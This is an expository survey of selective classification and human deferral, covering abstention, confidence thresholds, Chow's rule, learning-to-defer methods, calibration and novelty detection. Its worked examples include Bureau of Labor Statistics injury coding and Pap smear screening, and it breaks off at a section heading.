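# Selective Human Review and Expert Abstention in AI-Assisted Classification

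## Forced answers, abstention, deferral and storage

An AI classifier sorts cases into categories. It might label a cell image normal or abnormal, mark an email as spam or legitimate, or assign a written injury report one of the codes on an official list. In the simplest setup, it answers every time, however poorly the case fits the categories. With selective human review, the classifier answers some cases and leaves the others to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea back to papers of 1970. The approach is appealing because expert time is scarce and most cases are easy. But it depends on telling the hard cases from the easy ones beforehand, and nobody sees the mistake when that sorting fails.

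### One report, four designs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs a system of this kind. It surveys employers about workplace injuries and illnesses and turns their written descriptions into codes for details such as the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury and the event that caused it. Before survey year 2014, people chose all the codes. Since then, an algorithm has estimated the best code for each description, and the Bureau accepts that code only if the algorithm's confidence exceeds a set threshold.

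For example, a hospital might have reported in spring 2020 that a nurse had caught COVID-19 from a patient. The code list had no entry for the disease.

Forced classification puts a report in the nearest existing class. The Bureau of Labor Statistics filed actual COVID-19 reports under nature code 3299, "Other diseases due to viruses, not elsewhere classified". This leaves only a code shared with every other report in the class, and the Bureau produced no survey estimates that separately identified COVID-19.

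The number of COVID-19 cases could be estimated afterwards, largely by luck. On its *COVID-19* page, the National Safety Council counts 390,020 cases with days away from work in the leftover class in 2020. It assumes that nearly all of them involved COVID-19, because the class had shown no cases since 2016. (According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the count in most years was too low to publish.) Either way, the class had been almost empty, so the increase was easy to see. If the nearest class had been a busy one, such as influenza, the same reports would have been indistinguishable from the other cases in it.

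Abstention would leave the code blank. This is more honest than assigning a bad label, and a rising number of blanks is a warning, though a vague one. A blank for a new disease looks the same as a blank for a description too short to code, unless the system also stores its reason for declining. Each blank is also a case missing from the year's tables.

In 2020, the Bureau deferred every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, the share of nature codes that the algorithm assigned fell from 94% in 2019 to 73% in 2020. It was 95% in 2021, when the training data included COVID-19 cases. Deferral leaves a human label attached to the original text, which is what a classifier needs to learn from. But it did not add the missing category for the disease. The human coders had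 the same list of codes as the algorithm, so a coder who recognised the disease at once still had to write 3299.

An anomaly store would instead keep the report, with its text intact, alongside others that fit no known class until someone examined them as a group. Thousands of odd reports about the same virus are better grounds for a new category than a single report. The leftover code served as a crude anomaly store, though nobody designed it as one. The revised code list has had a specific entry for COVID-19 since data year 2023.

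Storage delays the answer. A patient can't wait for the group to fill up, and an office can't delay its annual statistics for long. But an office can combine the designs by giving the report code 3299 for this year's tables and keeping a flagged copy in the store. New categories can also reduce the share of codes that the algorithm assigns. Its share of nature codes dropped from 95% in 2022 to 72% in 2023, the year the Bureau moved its training data to the revised list. The change of list is the likely cause, since the algorithm's share of occupation codes, which belong to a separate classification, rose from 83% to 89% over the same period.

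### Confidence, calibration and coverage

Most systems choose what to hold back by confidence, the probability the classifier gives to its own answer. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are correct.

Coverage is the share of cases the classifier decides itself, and selective error is the error rate among those cases. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) sets this out with a classifier $f$ and a selection rule $g$, where $g(x)=1$ if the system keeps case $x$ and $0$ if it abstains. With $y$ as the correct label,

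$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb{E}[g(x)],\qquad \text{selective error}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\,g(x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}.$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that the classifier keeps and gets wrong. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same two quantities for language models, where $g$ keeps only answers whose confidence clears a cutoff. Raising the cutoff lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective error if confidence is a decent guide to correctness.

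Where to put the cutoff depends on what is fixed. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes maximising coverage with a ceiling on selective error from minimising selective error with a floor on coverage. An office with a fixed staff is close to the second case, because its reviewers can handle only a certain number of cases in a period, its review budget, and the classifier has to decide the rest. The simplest way to use the budget is to reject a fixed fraction of the cases, such as the least certain 10%, a method Schuster (2025) mentions in passing in *Abstaining machine learning*.

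Suppose an office receives 100,000 reports a year, and its classifier gets 5,000 of them wrong under forced classification. The office has a review budget of 10,000 reports, so it holds back the 10,000 the classifier is least certain about, which contain 3,000 of the errors. The classifier decides the other 90,000 and gets 2,000 wrong, so coverage is 90% and selective error is 2.2%.

The 10,000 deferred reports still need answers, so it would be misleading to say that errors fell from 5% to 2.2%. If reviewers get 10% of the deferred reports wrong, that adds 1,000 errors, for a total of 3,000.

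| What the office does | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers everything | 5,000 | 0 |
| Classifier abstains on the least certain 10,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewers decide the least certain 10,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Reviewers decide a random 10,000 | 5,500 | 0 |

The last row assumes that reviewers also get 10% of randomly chosen reports wrong, which may be too high because random reports are easier. A random 10,000 would contain only about 500 of the classifier's errors, and the reviewers would replace them with 1,000 of their own. Random review can therefore make the results worse, even with the same reviewers working the same hours. In this example, deferral helps only because the classifier's errors are concentrated where its confidence is low. Two thirds of the 3,000 errors that remain after deferral by confidence are among the 90,000 reports that no person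 reads, where only a random audit would find them.

The error rate also depends on whether the denominator includes deferred cases. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) does not count deferred images as diagnosed or as correctly classified. Alongside selective error, it reports a "generalized risk", the share of all images that the system accepted and misclassified. For the invented office, the generalized risk is 2.0%, close to the selective error of 2.2%. The two measures differ more at low coverage. A classifier that kept only 10,000 reports and got 500 wrong would have a selective error of 5% and a generalized risk of 0.5%.

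Choosing the 10,000 reports for review requires only that confidence put the cases in the right order. Calibration matters when someone has to estimate how many errors remain in the other 90,000. If the office's classifier is calibrated, its average confidence on those reports is about 97.8%. If it averaged 99.5% instead, with the cases in the same order, the same reports would go to review, but a manager would expect 450 errors among the rest and get 2,000.

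Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, found a case where the classifier with worse calibrated confidence was much better at ranking its predictions so that errors came last. They trained two small neural networks to call single cervical cells normal or abnormal, using a set of 917 images, and compared the better network with an average of the two. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (97.3% for the average, 96.6% for the single network). The average was worse calibrated: the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.034, against 0.025 for the single network. But when predictions were accepted in order of confidence, highest first, the single network's first error came once coverage passed 18.3%, and the average's came once it passed 72.8%. Albzour and Lam explain that averaging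 pulls confidence towards the middle of the range, which hurts calibration, but also reduces confident mistakes that only one network makes.

A single confidently misread image is enough to change the 72.8% figure, and Albzour and Lam warn against treating it as a validated threshold for a clinic. Their more stable measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is roughly selective error averaged over every level of coverage. It fell from 0.0045 to 0.0022 and was lower in all five test splits. With about 30 errors in the whole data set, this is weak evidence about cervical screening, but it is enough to establish that a better-calibrated classifier can be worse at choosing what to defer.

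### Unsure, unfamiliar, or too costly to get wrong

A case may go to a person because the classifier's confidence is low, because the case is unlike anything in the training data, or because a mistake would do serious harm. These reasons are easy to confuse, but a confidence threshold is designed to detect only the first.

Low confidence usually marks an ambiguous case, which is of a familiar kind but falls between known classes. Schuster's example is a dog with the size of one breed and the coat of another. More training data may not help. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that the classes may overlap on the features the classifier receives, or that the type of model may be too simple for the true pattern. When the classes overlap, a reviewer who has only those features may do no better than the classifier. Further information about the case, such as another test, would settle the matter.

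A novel case can pass a confidence threshold. A classifier that can only choose among dog breeds will label a photograph of a cat as one of them, possibly with high confidence. Most standard classifiers learn the boundary between classes but little about which inputs were common in training, so they treat a point far from all the training data but well to one side of the boundary as an easy case. Novel and ambiguous cases therefore need different detectors. Schuster observes that finding an outlier typically requires only the training inputs, while finding an ambiguous case also requires their labels and often the trained model. In 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics searched for two words instead of using either detector, which works when the novelty is already widely known.

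A classifier's confidence does not measure how serious an error would be. In the Pap smear study, the averaged model made fewer errors overall than the single network (25 against 31) but missed more abnormal cells (14 against 10). Albzour and Lam regard a missed abnormality as the more serious error, because a patient whose abnormal result passes as normal leaves the screening pathway. They acknowledge that their main measure weights both kinds of error equally. A clinic that cared about the difference could set its thresholds according to the harm each kind of error causes. It could also have a person check some of the cases that the classifier confidently calls normal, which a system that ranks by confidence alone would send for review last.

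It helps to tell the reviewer why a case was deferred. If the report is ambiguous, the reviewer wants to see the two leading candidates and the evidence for each. If it is novel, the reviewer needs to be allowed to say that nothing on the list fits. If it is high-stakes, the reviewer is there to provide an independent check, so it may be better to hide the classifier's answer.

### Whether "no answer" is a suspended judgement

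In epistemology, suspending judgement means taking a neutral stance on a question rather than believing or disbelieving an answer to it. Schuster asks whether an abstaining classifier does anything comparable, and answers that it depends on how the engineers built the classifier.

In what Schuster calls an attached system, a separate component handles abstention. Usually, a predictor picks an answer, say "malignant", and a rejector withholds it if the confidence is below a threshold. Schuster denies that this is suspended judgement, because suspension has to address the same question that belief would, here whether the tumour is malignant or benign. The predictor has already answered that question, and the rejector addresses a different one, whether the answer is certain enough.

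A merged system learns to abstain as part of learning to classify. In one training method, people label certain examples, such as blurred photographs, "abstention". "No answer" is then one more output class, learned in the same way as "malignant", and Schuster accepts that it is no longer a refusal to choose among the defined answers. The other method uses only ordinary labels and changes the training penalties to 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one, and a small value, such as 0.2, for abstaining, whatever the truth is. The system learns when abstaining carries a lower expected penalty than guessing. Schuster finds this second method the closest match to a person who thinks a question has an answer but that the present evidence doesn't settle it.

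Her case against attached systems is weaker than it looks, because it treats the predictor and the rejector as two systems when they could also be treated as one. A doctor who has a hunch, notices that it is weak and declines to give a diagnosis has done something very similar, and most people would say that she had suspended judgement. A prediction of 51% "malignant" and 49% "benign" also settles very little.

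The practical argument is stronger. Schuster prefers merged systems partly because they can point to the features that led to an abstention. She describes an experiment in which Thulasidasan and colleagues scrambled the labels on 10% of their training images and added a smudge to each of those images. No image was labelled "abstention", but the system learned to abstain on smudged images, and heat maps identified the smudge as the deciding feature. When the researchers instead scrambled the labels of all the monkey pictures, typical monkey features triggered abstention. An attached system can report only that its confidence was too low and the probabilities it gave each class.

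However, an attached system keeps a provisional answer on file, and an office can change its threshold in an afternoon. Hendrickx and colleagues note that changing how often a jointly trained system abstains can require retraining it from scratch. This difference probably outweighs the philosophical merits of joint training for anyone who has to fit deferrals to a review budget that changes from month to month.

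In *Computer Says*, an editorial on AI in medicine, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma describe epistemic humility as a disposition to acknowledge the limits of one's knowledge and a willingness to share those limits with others. Whether or not a classifier can have dispositions, its builders can make it report its limits. Someone who reopens an uncoded report from 2020 can work from a note that gives influenza 40% and other virus 35% and warns that the text resembles nothing in the training data, whereas an empty field gives them no information.

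## Decision rules for when a classifier should hand a case to a person

Whether a case is worth a person's time depends on how serious a mistake would be, how much time and money a review takes and how often the reviewer would be wrong. A decision rule turns these quantities into a test the system can apply to each case. The oldest rule does not take the reviewer into account.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way to trade errors against abstentions. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1, and abstaining costs a fixed amount $d$. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the most likely class for case $x$. If the classifier answers, its best choice is that class, and it will be wrong with probability $1-m(x)$. The expected cost of answering is therefore $1-m(x)$, and the cost of abstaining is $d$. The classifier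 should abstain when

$$1-m(x)>d,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad m(x)<1-d.$$

If an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of $d=0.1$, the classifier answers only when it is at least 90% confident. No other rule that uses the same probabilities has a lower expected loss, because this one takes the option with the lower expected loss on every case. On a yes/no question, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the classifier should always answer once $d$ reaches 0.5.

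Chow also showed that the error rate follows from the rate of abstention. Cases exactly at the cutoff are wrong with probability $d$. If a tiny increase in $d$ leads the classifier to answer another 100 cases, it will get about $100d$ of them wrong. Adding up these increments gives

$$\text{errors as a share of all cases}=\int_0^d s\,\mathrm{d}A(s),$$

where $A(s)$ is the coverage when abstaining costs $s$. An office could therefore estimate its errors by counting how many cases fall below each cutoff, without knowing a single correct label. That is convenient, but the estimate is only as good as the classifier's probabilities.

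### Adding a reviewer who makes mistakes

When a person decides the cases that the classifier gives up, abstaining no longer has a fixed cost, because the person may be wrong too. Let an error cost $C$ and a review cost $r$, and let the reviewer be wrong on a fraction $q$ of such cases. Deferral then costs $r+qC$ on average, while letting the classifier answer costs $(1-m)C$. Deferral is cheaper when

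$$m(x)<1-q-\frac{r}{C}.$$

Suppose an error costs £100, a review costs £5, and the reviewer is wrong on 10% of deferred cases. Deferring a case therefore has an expected cost of £15, made up of £5 for the review and £10 for the 10% chance of a £100 error. The classifier's answer has the same expected cost at a confidence of 0.85, so cases below that should go to the reviewer. With a perfect reviewer the threshold is 0.95, and with one who is wrong 30% of the time, it is 0.65. In all three examples, a review pays for itself only if it cuts the chance of an error by more than five percentage points.

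The office has to estimate $q$ from the kind of case it would defer. A reviewer might be wrong on 2% of all reports but on 20% of those that are hard for the classifier. Using the 2% rate would set the threshold at 0.93, when it should be 0.75.

An office with a fixed review budget can defer its least certain cases until the reviewers' time runs out. The confidence of the last deferred case then indicates whether the budget is about right. If that confidence is 0.80, the last review replaced an expected cost of £20 with one of £15, and more reviewing would probably save money. If it is 0.90, the office spent £15 to avoid an expected cost of £10.

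### Coverage against selective error

An office often cannot put a number on the harm an error does, but it can still look at how selective error (the error rate on the cases the classifier decides) changes with coverage (the share of cases it decides). *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named this the risk-coverage trade-off. To plot it, the office sorts past cases by confidence, lets the classifier decide more and more of them, starting with the most confident, and records the error rate on the decided cases at each step.

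Hospital data give an example with a steep curve. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) trained a model to assign each of 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways, which an algorithm had inferred from the records. The model misclassified most of the stays, but its confidence was a good indicator of which ones it got wrong.

| Confidence cutoff | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
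| None | 100% | 65.2% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 35.7% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 13.6% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Each increase in the cutoff reduced selective error, but an office that tolerated a 7% error rate would still have to send 97% of cases to people.

El-Yaniv and Wiener worked out what is achievable when there is no noise, meaning that the features of a case determine its label. Then the only reason to abstain is a lack of training data. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that abstains for this reason. It represents each incoming question as a point in space and keeps the points that an expert has labelled. It answers only if a new point lies inside the region spanned by earlier points with the same label. It sends all other questions to the expert, whose answers enlarge the regions. If the true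 regions are convex (without dents or holes) and the expert is always right, this classifier never makes a mistake. But the number of cases needed to learn the regions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and language models represent text in many dimensions. Réveillard and colleagues therefore also offer a version that answers more cases itself but is sometimes wrong.

Most real classes overlap, so a practical guarantee has to tolerate some errors. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) proposes a method in which the user sets an acceptable error rate on the cases a trained network accepts, and the network rejects enough cases to stay within that limit with high probability. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that, unlike for Chow's cost-based problem, nobody had yet formally shown how best to maximise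 coverage under such a limit, even when the true probabilities are known.

A higher cutoff doesn't always reduce selective error. Suppose a classifier gets 90% right among 1,000 cases with confidence above 0.9, and 95% right among another 1,000 with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. Raising the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.9 discards the better group, and accuracy falls from 92.5% to 90%. Doku calls such a band an inversion zone. The confidence gate theorem states that accuracy among the accepted cases never falls as the cutoff rises if, and only if, there are no inversion zones. In symbols, for every pair of cutoffs $a<b$,

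$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid a\le c<b)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{correct}\mid c\ge b),$$

where $c$ is the confidence. The proof takes one step. Accuracy above $a$ is a weighted average of accuracy above $b$ and accuracy in the band between them, so removing the band can only help if the band is no better than what remains.

This comes close to restating the question, and Doku concedes that the conditions essentially require "that confidence means what it should". The theorem is still useful as a check before deployment, because one can sort labelled cases into confidence bands and look for a band that does better than the cases above it. In the hospital data, accuracy rose across five bands from 23% to 94%. In advertising data, a hand-tuned score failed the check because 9.3% of the visits it rated "low" ended in a purchase or similar outcome, against 6.9% of those it rated "medium". A simple statistical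 model trained on the same features put the bands in the right order.

### Two thresholds and diminishing returns

For a yes/no decision, a system can apply two thresholds to a single score $p$, the probability of "yes". It answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses this rule for calibrated scores and perfect reviewers. Without review, the system would choose the likelier answer and be wrong with probability $\min\{p,1-p\}$. A perfect reviewer removes this chance of error, so review helps most at $p=0.5$. The review band should therefore be centred on 0.5 if the aim is to maximise the number of correct answers.

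The band moves when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a missed abnormality costs £1,000, a false alarm costs £100, and a perfect review costs £5. If $p$ is the probability of an abnormality, answering "normal" has an expected cost of £1,000 × $p$, and answering "abnormal" has an expected cost of £100 × $(1-p)$. Review is cheaper than either answer when $p$ is between 0.005 and 0.95. The clinic should therefore have someone check an image that the classifier is 99% sure is normal, but accept one that it is 96% sure is abnormal. Muric and Minton mention unequal costs but don't pursue them.

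The F1 score combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds). The cutoff that maximises F1 is at or below 0.5, and the best review band for F1 is generally lopsided.

Muric and Minton simulated batches of 10,000 cases to see how much human review helps. They drew the scores from three invented distributions and tried 900 pairs of thresholds, with 100 runs for each. In the balanced distribution, where most scores lay near 0 or 1, reviewing 20% of the cases gave an F1 of about 0.93 at best, and further review added less and less. Precision rose quickly and then levelled off, while recall improved more gradually.

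Reviewing the least certain cases first produces diminishing returns by construction, because the most valuable reviews come first. The simulation shows how quickly the returns decline. The balanced distribution implies about 1,180 errors in 10,000 cases without review. Reviewing the least certain 2,000 cases would correct about 470 of those errors, the next 2,000 about 300, and the last 2,000 only about 65.

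A flattening curve doesn't tell an office where to stop, though. That depends on costs and on the reviewer. Applying the £100 error and the £5 review to the same distribution gives very different workloads:

| Reviewer's error rate | Defer below | Share of cases deferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 81% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 28% |
| 30% | 0.65 | 1% |

Review is worth continuing far into the flat part of the curve if the reviewer is perfect, but hardly worth starting if the reviewer is poor. Muric and Minton assume perfect reviewers to isolate the effect of the thresholds, but this assumption affects the right amount of review more than anything they vary.

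They also found that a distribution weighted towards "no" required much more review than one weighted towards "yes". They attributed this to lower confidence, but a score of 0.05 is as confident as a score of 0.95. If the two distributions are mirror images, as their parameters suggest, review corrects the same number of errors in both. The difference would then come from F1, which doesn't count correct "no" answers.

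Muric and Minton also applied the method to a working system that decides whether two records refer to the same thing. The estimated F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to review. They had no correct labels for these pairs, so they calculated the errors from the system's own probabilities, much as Chow's formula allows. The result shows that the procedure runs on real scores, but not that the system makes as few mistakes as those scores imply. Muric and Minton say it is not a test in the usual sense.

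### Learning to defer

All these thresholds treat the reviewer as equally reliable on every deferred case. Suppose one injury report uses trade shorthand that most coders know but the classifier handles badly. Another falls on the border between two codes, and coders often choose the wrong one. The classifier gives its answer on each report a confidence of 0.80. As before, an error costs £100 and a review costs £5.

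| Report | Classifier's confidence | Reviewer's error rate | Cost if classifier decides | Cost if reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade shorthand | 0.80 | 5% | £20 | £10 |
| Border between two codes | 0.80 | 25% | £20 | £30 |

Only the report written in shorthand should go to the reviewer. A confidence threshold can't separate the two reports, so it defers both or neither, at a total cost of £40 either way. Deferring only the shorthand report costs £30. The decision should depend on the reviewer's advantage on each case, which is the classifier's chance of error minus the reviewer's. Here, deferring a case saves money on average when that advantage exceeds 0.05.

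Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate this advantage from data. The name and an early version come from Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018). Training produces two things, a classifier $f$ and a selector $s$, which decides for each case whether to keep it ($s=0$) or defer it ($s=1$). In the notation of Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, slightly simplified, the loss on a case with correct label $y$ and reviewer's answer $h$ is

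$$\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ne y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x)=0\}+\big(\mathbf{1}\{h\ne y\}+\delta\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x)=1\}.$$

If the system keeps a case, its loss is the classifier's error. If it defers, its loss is the reviewer's error plus a penalty $\delta$ for using the reviewer's time. In the example above, $\delta$ would be 0.05. Pugnana and colleagues note that most of the literature sets $\delta$ to zero, which amounts to ignoring the time experts spend on review.

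Each training case needs two labels, the correct answer and the reviewer's answer. Offices often have only the reviewer's answer and treat it as correct. This makes the reviewer right by definition on every training case, so without a penalty for deferring, the selector could do no better than defer every case. The correct label has to come from another source, such as a panel, a later test or the eventual outcome.

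Counting errors gives a loss that jumps between 0 and 1, which is hard to minimise directly, so researchers train on a smoother substitute. Madras and colleagues used cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the correct label shrinks. They applied it to the classifier on kept cases and to the reviewer on deferred ones. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) instead added "defer" as a class with its own score, and the system defers when that score is the highest. Training raises the score of the correct class on every case, and also raises the score of "defer" on cases that the reviewer got right. In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, Mao (2025) describes Mozannar and Sontag's substitute as Bayes-consistent, which means that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also minimises the original loss.

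When the classifier and the selector train together, the loss does not count the classifier's mistakes on deferred cases, so the classifier can specialise in the cases it will keep. This helps if reviewers are always available, but it can leave the classifier undertrained. On a set of chest X-rays, Pugnana and colleagues found that adding a penalty of 0.2 for each deferral during training improved accuracy by roughly 3% when the system had to decide 80% or 90% of the cases itself. An office whose reviewers may be away should probably train with a deferral penalty even if it regards their time as free. Alternatively, it can train the classifier as usual, freeze it, and then train only the selector.

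Mozannar, Lang and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding an optimal linear classifier and deferral rule is NP-hard in general, as Muric and Minton report. A linear classifier or rule separates cases with a flat boundary. A problem is NP-hard if no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Anyone who knew the classifier's and the person's error probabilities for a case could decide whether to defer it by subtraction, but fitting two restricted models to data at once is hard because the best boundary for each depends on the other.

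The substitutes get around this, but according to Mao, the same 2023 work showed that Mozannar and Sontag's substitute can miss a perfect classifier and deferral rule even when the chosen family of models contains such a pair. Its guarantee assumes models flexible enough to fit any pattern, which an office using simple models doesn't have.

### Choosing among several reviewers

With several reviewers, the system compares their total costs. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, write the best choice for case $x$ as

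$$\arg\min_j\;\big\{\mathbb{E}[\text{loss of expert } j\mid x]+\text{fee}_j\big\}.$$

The classifier can count as one of the experts, with a fee of zero. Suppose a wrong code costs £100 and the classifier has a 30% chance of getting a toxicology report wrong, so its expected cost is £30. A general coder who charges £5 and is wrong on 40% of such reports has an expected cost of £45, and a specialist who charges £20 and is wrong on 5% has an expected cost of £25, so the report should go to the specialist. A report about a broken wrist, which all three would nearly always code correctly, should stay with the classifier because it charges no fee.

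Standard training for deferral to multiple experts needs every expert's answer on every training case, so 10,000 cases and five experts require 50,000 answers. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce this number by asking at most one expert about each case. They keep a set of candidate routing rules that still fit the data and are more likely to ask when those rules disagree about the expert. In their experiments, this matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries. The method reduces only the number of expert answers, because it assumes the correct labels are already available.

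Montreuil and colleagues extend the choice to what information the expert receives. One fraud investigator might do much better with a customer's transaction history, while another gains nothing from it. The system has to choose the expert and the information together, before it has seen the information. They show that a natural way of training such a system, multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information, can favour the wrong expert even with perfect knowledge of the costs. In their example, one expert has a cost of 0.10 without the extra information and 0.90 with it, and another has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information, but training can favour the second because the 0.90 option counts against the first, even though nobody would ever use that option.

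### Combining what the person and the machine know

Deferral gives the whole decision to either the machine or a person. Pugnana and colleagues argue that this can waste information, and construct a worst case in which two yes/no facts together determine which of four diagnoses is correct. The machine has one fact, such as a pattern in the vital signs, and the doctor learns the other from the patient's history. Each fact narrows the four diagnoses to two, so the machine and the doctor are each right half the time, and the system's accuracy is one half however it divides the cases between them. If the doctor gives the machine the second fact instead of a diagnosis, the machine can combine the two facts and always be right.

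An alternative called "learning to ask" trains two models. The standard model uses only the ordinary inputs, while the enriched model also uses what the expert provides, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a statement of how sure the expert is. When the expert can help with only a fraction of the cases, the best rule is to ask about those where the enriched model reduces the expected loss most. This is the same as the reviewer's advantage, except that it compares the machine alone with the machine and the person together.

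The constructed case proves that deferral can do worse than asking, but not that it often does. Pugnana and colleagues compared the two on about 4,400 real chest X-rays, using readings from at least three doctors per image, for four conditions, to simulate an expert. When the expert supplied only a verdict of healthy or not, learning to ask did about as well as learning to defer, and both barely beat the expert alone. When the enriched model instead received the share of doctors who had reported each condition, it was up to about 5% more accurate than deferral.

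This gain was largest when the system consulted the expert on 90% of the images, and the combination beat both the expert alone and the machine alone only when it consulted the expert on at least 95%. The comparison also favours learning to ask, because the shares summarise the opinions of several doctors while deferral got the simulated verdict of one, so some of the improvement may come from having more readers. Still, the experiment suggests that a reviewer who records which findings are present, and how certain each one is, gives the system more useful information than one who only picks a label.

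### Calibration, stable data and stable reviewers

A threshold set by cost requires calibrated confidence scores. If a classifier is right on only 75% of the cases to which it gives a confidence of 0.90, the office in the running example accepts those cases at an expected cost of £25 each when review would cost £15. Even a classifier that is well calibrated on average can be overconfident in one class and underconfident in another. A single cutoff then accepts too many cases of the first class and defers too many of the second. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results on remote-sensing images.

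The guarantees also assume that new cases resemble those on which the office set its thresholds. Novel cases break this assumption, and gradual change can cause problems too. Doku tested this on 100,000 film ratings, using a model that predicted viewers' ratings and based its confidence on how many ratings it had already seen for the viewer and the film. When the test used entirely new viewers, withholding the 25% of predictions with the lowest confidence reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. When the model trained on early ratings and predicted later ones, withholding 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035, which was worse than answering everything.

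Doku's explanation is that the two tests involved different kinds of uncertainty. A count of past ratings is a good measure of missing data, but it can't show whether a viewer's taste has changed, and a long record of old preferences may make a prediction look safer than it is. Recalibrating on recent data didn't help (the average error with 15% withheld was 1.032, against 1.028 without recalibration), because new thresholds leave the cases in the same misleading order. Doku reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001 at 25% by training five versions of the model and withholding predictions on which they disagreed.

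These differences are small and come from one data set, and Doku acknowledges that the evidence of failure rests mainly on that data set. Doku also counts how often the curve moved in the wrong direction, but this is a weak measure because withholding predictions at random produced as many wrong moves as withholding them by rating count. The overall rise in error from 1.021 to 1.035 is more persuasive, since the error moved only between 1.024 and 1.028 when predictions were withheld at random.

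Finally, the mathematics assumes that reviewers' performance is fixed. In learning to defer, reviewers are assumed to answer as well after deployment as they did in the training data. The training answers may come from ordinary work, with easy and hard cases mixed together, while a working deferral system sends reviewers mostly hard ones. A longer queue, or a screen that displays the classifier's answer, could change their performance further. Suppose that reviewers' error rate on deferred cases rises from 10% to 30%. The threshold should then fall from 0.85 to 0.65. If the office keeps it at 0.85, a case with a confidence of 0.80 still goes to review, at an expected cost of £35 instead of the £20 it would cost to accept the classifier's answer. The classifier's scores don't change, so the office will notice the problem only if it keeps checking its reviewers' answers against correct labels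 from an independent source.

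## Unfamiliar cases and how they are detected, stored and named

A classifier can be extremely confident about a case that belongs to none of its classes. For example, a classifier trained only on dog breeds can label a cat as one of those breeds.

Suppose a fish market sorts two species by length. The smaller species averages 30 cm and the larger 40 cm, both with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the market receives equal numbers of each. If lengths follow a bell curve, the probability that a fish of length $L$ belongs to the larger species is

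$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2u}},\qquad u=\frac{L-35}{5}.$$

| Length | Probability of the larger species | Distance from the nearer average |
|---|---|---|
| 35 cm | 50% | 1 standard deviation |
| 40 cm | 88% | 0 |
| 85 cm | 99.9999998% | 9 standard deviations |

A threshold of 90% sends the first two fish to a person and accepts the 85 cm one, which is almost certainly neither species. Bayes' rule explains why:

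$$P(\text{larger}\mid L)=\frac{P(L\mid\text{larger})}{P(L\mid\text{larger})+P(L\mid\text{smaller})}.$$

At 85 cm, both terms on the right are tiny, but the one for the larger species is nearly 500 million times the other. The division removes how small both terms are, so the result does not reflect that neither species produces fish this long.

### Scores for unfamiliarity

An ambiguity score measures how close a case is to fitting two or more known classes equally well. A novelty score measures how far the case is from the training data, regardless of which class it most resembles. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) attributes uncertainty about novel cases to missing data, so adding such cases to the training set reduces it.

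The simplest novelty score is a distance, such as the one in the last column of the table. Another option is density, an estimate of how common such inputs were in the training set. A system can estimate it separately for each class and take the highest value,

$$v(x)=\max_y P(X=x\mid Y=y),$$

and then reject the case if $v(x)$ is too low. Unlike confidence, this score doesn't divide by the total, so it stays tiny for the 85 cm fish. A one-class classifier skips the estimate and draws a boundary around the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system whose novelty score withholds predictions for patients younger than those it was trained on.

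Novelty scores can miss unfamiliar cases. If a third species averaged 38 cm, a score that used only length could not pick out its fish. An 85 cm entry might also be a 35 cm fish whose length was mistyped. One odd case is rarely enough to tell a mistake from a discovery, which is a good reason to keep it until others like it turn up.

### Waiting for a group

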